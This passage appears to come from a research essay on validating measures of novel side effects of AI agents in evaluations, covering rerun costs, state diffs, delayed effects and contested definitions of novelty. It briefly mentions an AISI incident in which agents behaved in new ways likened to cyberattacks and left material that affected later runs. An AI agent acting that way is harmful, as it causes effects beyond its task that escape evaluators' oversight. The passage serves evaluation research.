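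Reruns are also expensive. Showing that an effect's probability is below about 1% takes 300 base-model runs per task, or 30,000 runs for 100 tasks. The state judge used by Setia and colleagues cost about $0.51 per run with GPT-4.1 and $0.036 with a DeepSeek model. Using it on all 30,000 runs would cost about $15,000 or $1,100, respectively, in addition to the cost of running the agents. A program that computes state diffs should be cheaper than either.

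Sharing data would reduce the resources needed for validation. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 graphics processors to collect their results, then released them so that designers of new benchmarks could compare their own results using much less computing time. Researchers could also release state diffs if they removed private information first.

### Obstacles that more data would not remove

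Different environments have no common description of state. An office has events and mailboxes, a software project has files and branches, and a shop has orders and refunds. Engineers could translate these into general categories, such as data deleted, access granted, money spent and outsiders contacted. But deciding which details to keep would take more than technical judgment, because the ugly duckling theorem shows that no choice of features is neutral.

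Delayed effects are also partly a practical problem. Evaluators can take more snapshots, keep the sandbox running for another day or replay likely later events, but they have to stop recording eventually, and an effect may appear afterwards. In AISI's incident, some consequences of one run appeared only when agents in other runs used material it had left behind. Evaluators who stopped recording each run when it ended would attribute those consequences entirely to the later agents. Evaluators should state how long they watched, because validation can support claims only about effects that appeared within that time.

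Experts could rank the same runs differently and still be right if they used different reference sets. AISI described the agents' behaviour as new, and it was new for AI agents in its tests, but someone who compared it with human cyberattacks might find many precedents. A designer therefore has to choose the reference set before asking for labels. A score validated with one set may not work with another.

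Even if researchers agree on what kind of reference set to use, the set may be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that having few known solutions can bias their novelty score, and three of their 18 tasks have only one. Among the other tasks, the average distance between known solutions ranges from 25.00 to 71.67, so a solution at a distance of 40 might be unusual for one task and ordinary for another. Converting scores to percentiles within each task would help with comparisons across tasks, but it wouldn't supply the missing solutions.

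People may also disagree about what novelty means. Bean and colleagues classified 47.8% of the definitions in their review as contested, and a definition of "novel effects" would probably be contested too. Novelty may also not be a single quantity. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that don't have to correlate. Similarly, a plan that grants access in a new way may spend money in the usual way. Low correlations between these parts wouldn't show that the score is invalid, but they would make one overall number hard to interpret. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such parts separately. A designer who did this for permissions, money and messages might find that the score is valid for permissions, where each change is clearly recorded, but not for messages, where much of the effect depends on what the recipients do.
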